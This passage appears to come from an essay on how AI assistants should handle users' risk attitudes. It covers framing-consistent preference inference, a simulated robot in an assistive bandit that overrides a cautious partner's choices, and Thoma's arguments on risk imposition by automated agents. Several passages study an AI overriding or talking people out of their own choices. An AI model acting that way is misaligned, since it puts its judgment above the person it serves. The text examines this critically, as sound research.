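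The assistant can check the patient's choice without relying on her opinion of herself by comparing her answers across different descriptions, or frames. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed ranking one option above another only if the person's choices agree across frames, after setting aside choices that rest on a clear mistake such as a false belief. If the patient refuses both when she hears that 95 in 100 patients recover and when she hears that 5 in 100 end up in severe pain, the assistant should respect her refusal. If her answer changes, this method gives no ranking. The method can't detect a bias that affects every frame equally, so consistent answers don't prove that her caution is reasonable.

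Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) developed methods for inferring preferences from many people's choices when framing affects those choices. Suppose that 70% of patients accept the operation when they hear about recoveries and 40% when they hear about severe pain. If the descriptions never sway anyone in the opposite direction, 40% would accept under both descriptions, 30% would refuse under both, and 30% would switch. So among patients whose choice doesn't depend on the description, 57% want the operation. Applying that figure to the switchers requires assuming that they have similar preferences, which may be false if, say, the most undecided people are the easiest to sway.

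Later regret is a poor measure because it depends mostly on luck. If the assistant talked a hundred such patients into the operation, about 95 would be cured and probably grateful, even if their original refusals had been reasonable. An assistant trained on gratitude would learn to recommend almost any gamble that usually succeeds. It would be better to ask patients, whether their results were good or bad, if they would make the same choice again at the same odds.

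### A robot that removes its partner's caution

Some systems already respect or correct these attitudes. The method that lowers the rationality parameter for biased answers in RLHF treats the bias as an error, whereas a robo-adviser that averages a client's portfolio choices keeps whatever risk attitude the client expresses. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) went further and let a simulated robot override a cautious partner.

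A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs the player has to learn by trying them. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version in which a robot helps a person who is still learning what she likes. The robot sees her choices but not her rewards. They found that a person who does better alone does not always do better with the robot, because the result also depends on how much the robot can learn from her choices.

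In Koller and colleagues' version, the simulated person distorts payoffs and probabilities as prospect theory describes. The robot knows her parameters and sees which type of reward each choice produces, but not what that reward is worth to her. It looks for values that would explain her choices so far, removes the distortion, and picks the option with the highest average. The researchers ran 300 trials of 300 rounds in each of two settings and compared the results with a standard learning rule that has no bias:

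| Average total reward | Cautious person alone | Person with robot | Unbiased rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option better on average | 81.98 | 84.12 | 100.44 |
| Safe option better on average | 161.41 | 159.18 | 155.94 |

When caution led to worse results, the robot made up only about 12% of the shortfall, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The robot made results significantly worse when caution helped. This is weak support for correction, especially since the robot was given the person's exact parameters. Koller and colleagues suggest that the person's bias also changes how they explore the options, which the method doesn't undo.

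The experiment also can't show that the robot was right to intervene, because scoring success by total reward assumes that the person's caution has no value to her.

### One person's risk and everyone's

Total reward is a more natural goal when an assistant makes the same choice many times. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines an automated rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer has to settle a hundred such cases at once, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the risky one saves 150 on average and has about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

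Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in her lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

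The right attitude to risk therefore depends on whom the machine represents. If it acts for an individual user, it should be able to match that user's caution, perhaps through an adjustable setting. If it acts for a manufacturer or regulator that controls thousands of similar decisions, Thoma argues that it should be risk-neutral in each one. She thinks both answers have drawbacks. Designing for individuals almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. Designing for the best overall outcome gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leaves users with decisions they would not have made.

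How much the total should count also depends on who bears the risk. Someone with linear value and a λ of 2.25 would refuse a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $10. If she makes a hundred such tosses, she gains $500 on average and has a 0.04% chance of losing money overall. An assistant that handles all her small gambles therefore has a good reason to accept them for her own sake. But if a hundred different people make one toss each, about 50 of them lose $10, and the others' winnings don't compensate them.

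The back operation is more like the second case. If a hospital's assistant persuaded 1,000 similar patients to have it, about 950 would be cured and 50 would be left in severe pain. The total corrected utility would rise from 910 to 950, and the hospital could be almost sure of an improvement. But each patient would still face the same 5% risk and would not benefit from the other patients' recoveries.

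An assistant that acts for one person may not know how cautious she is. Thoma mentions a principle that Buchak defended in 2017, that someone choosing for others without knowing their risk attitudes should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For the patient, that would mean leaving her refusal in place. Applying the principle to each coin toss separately would cost the person with a hundred tosses about $500, so the assistant also has to consider how many similar risks she will face.
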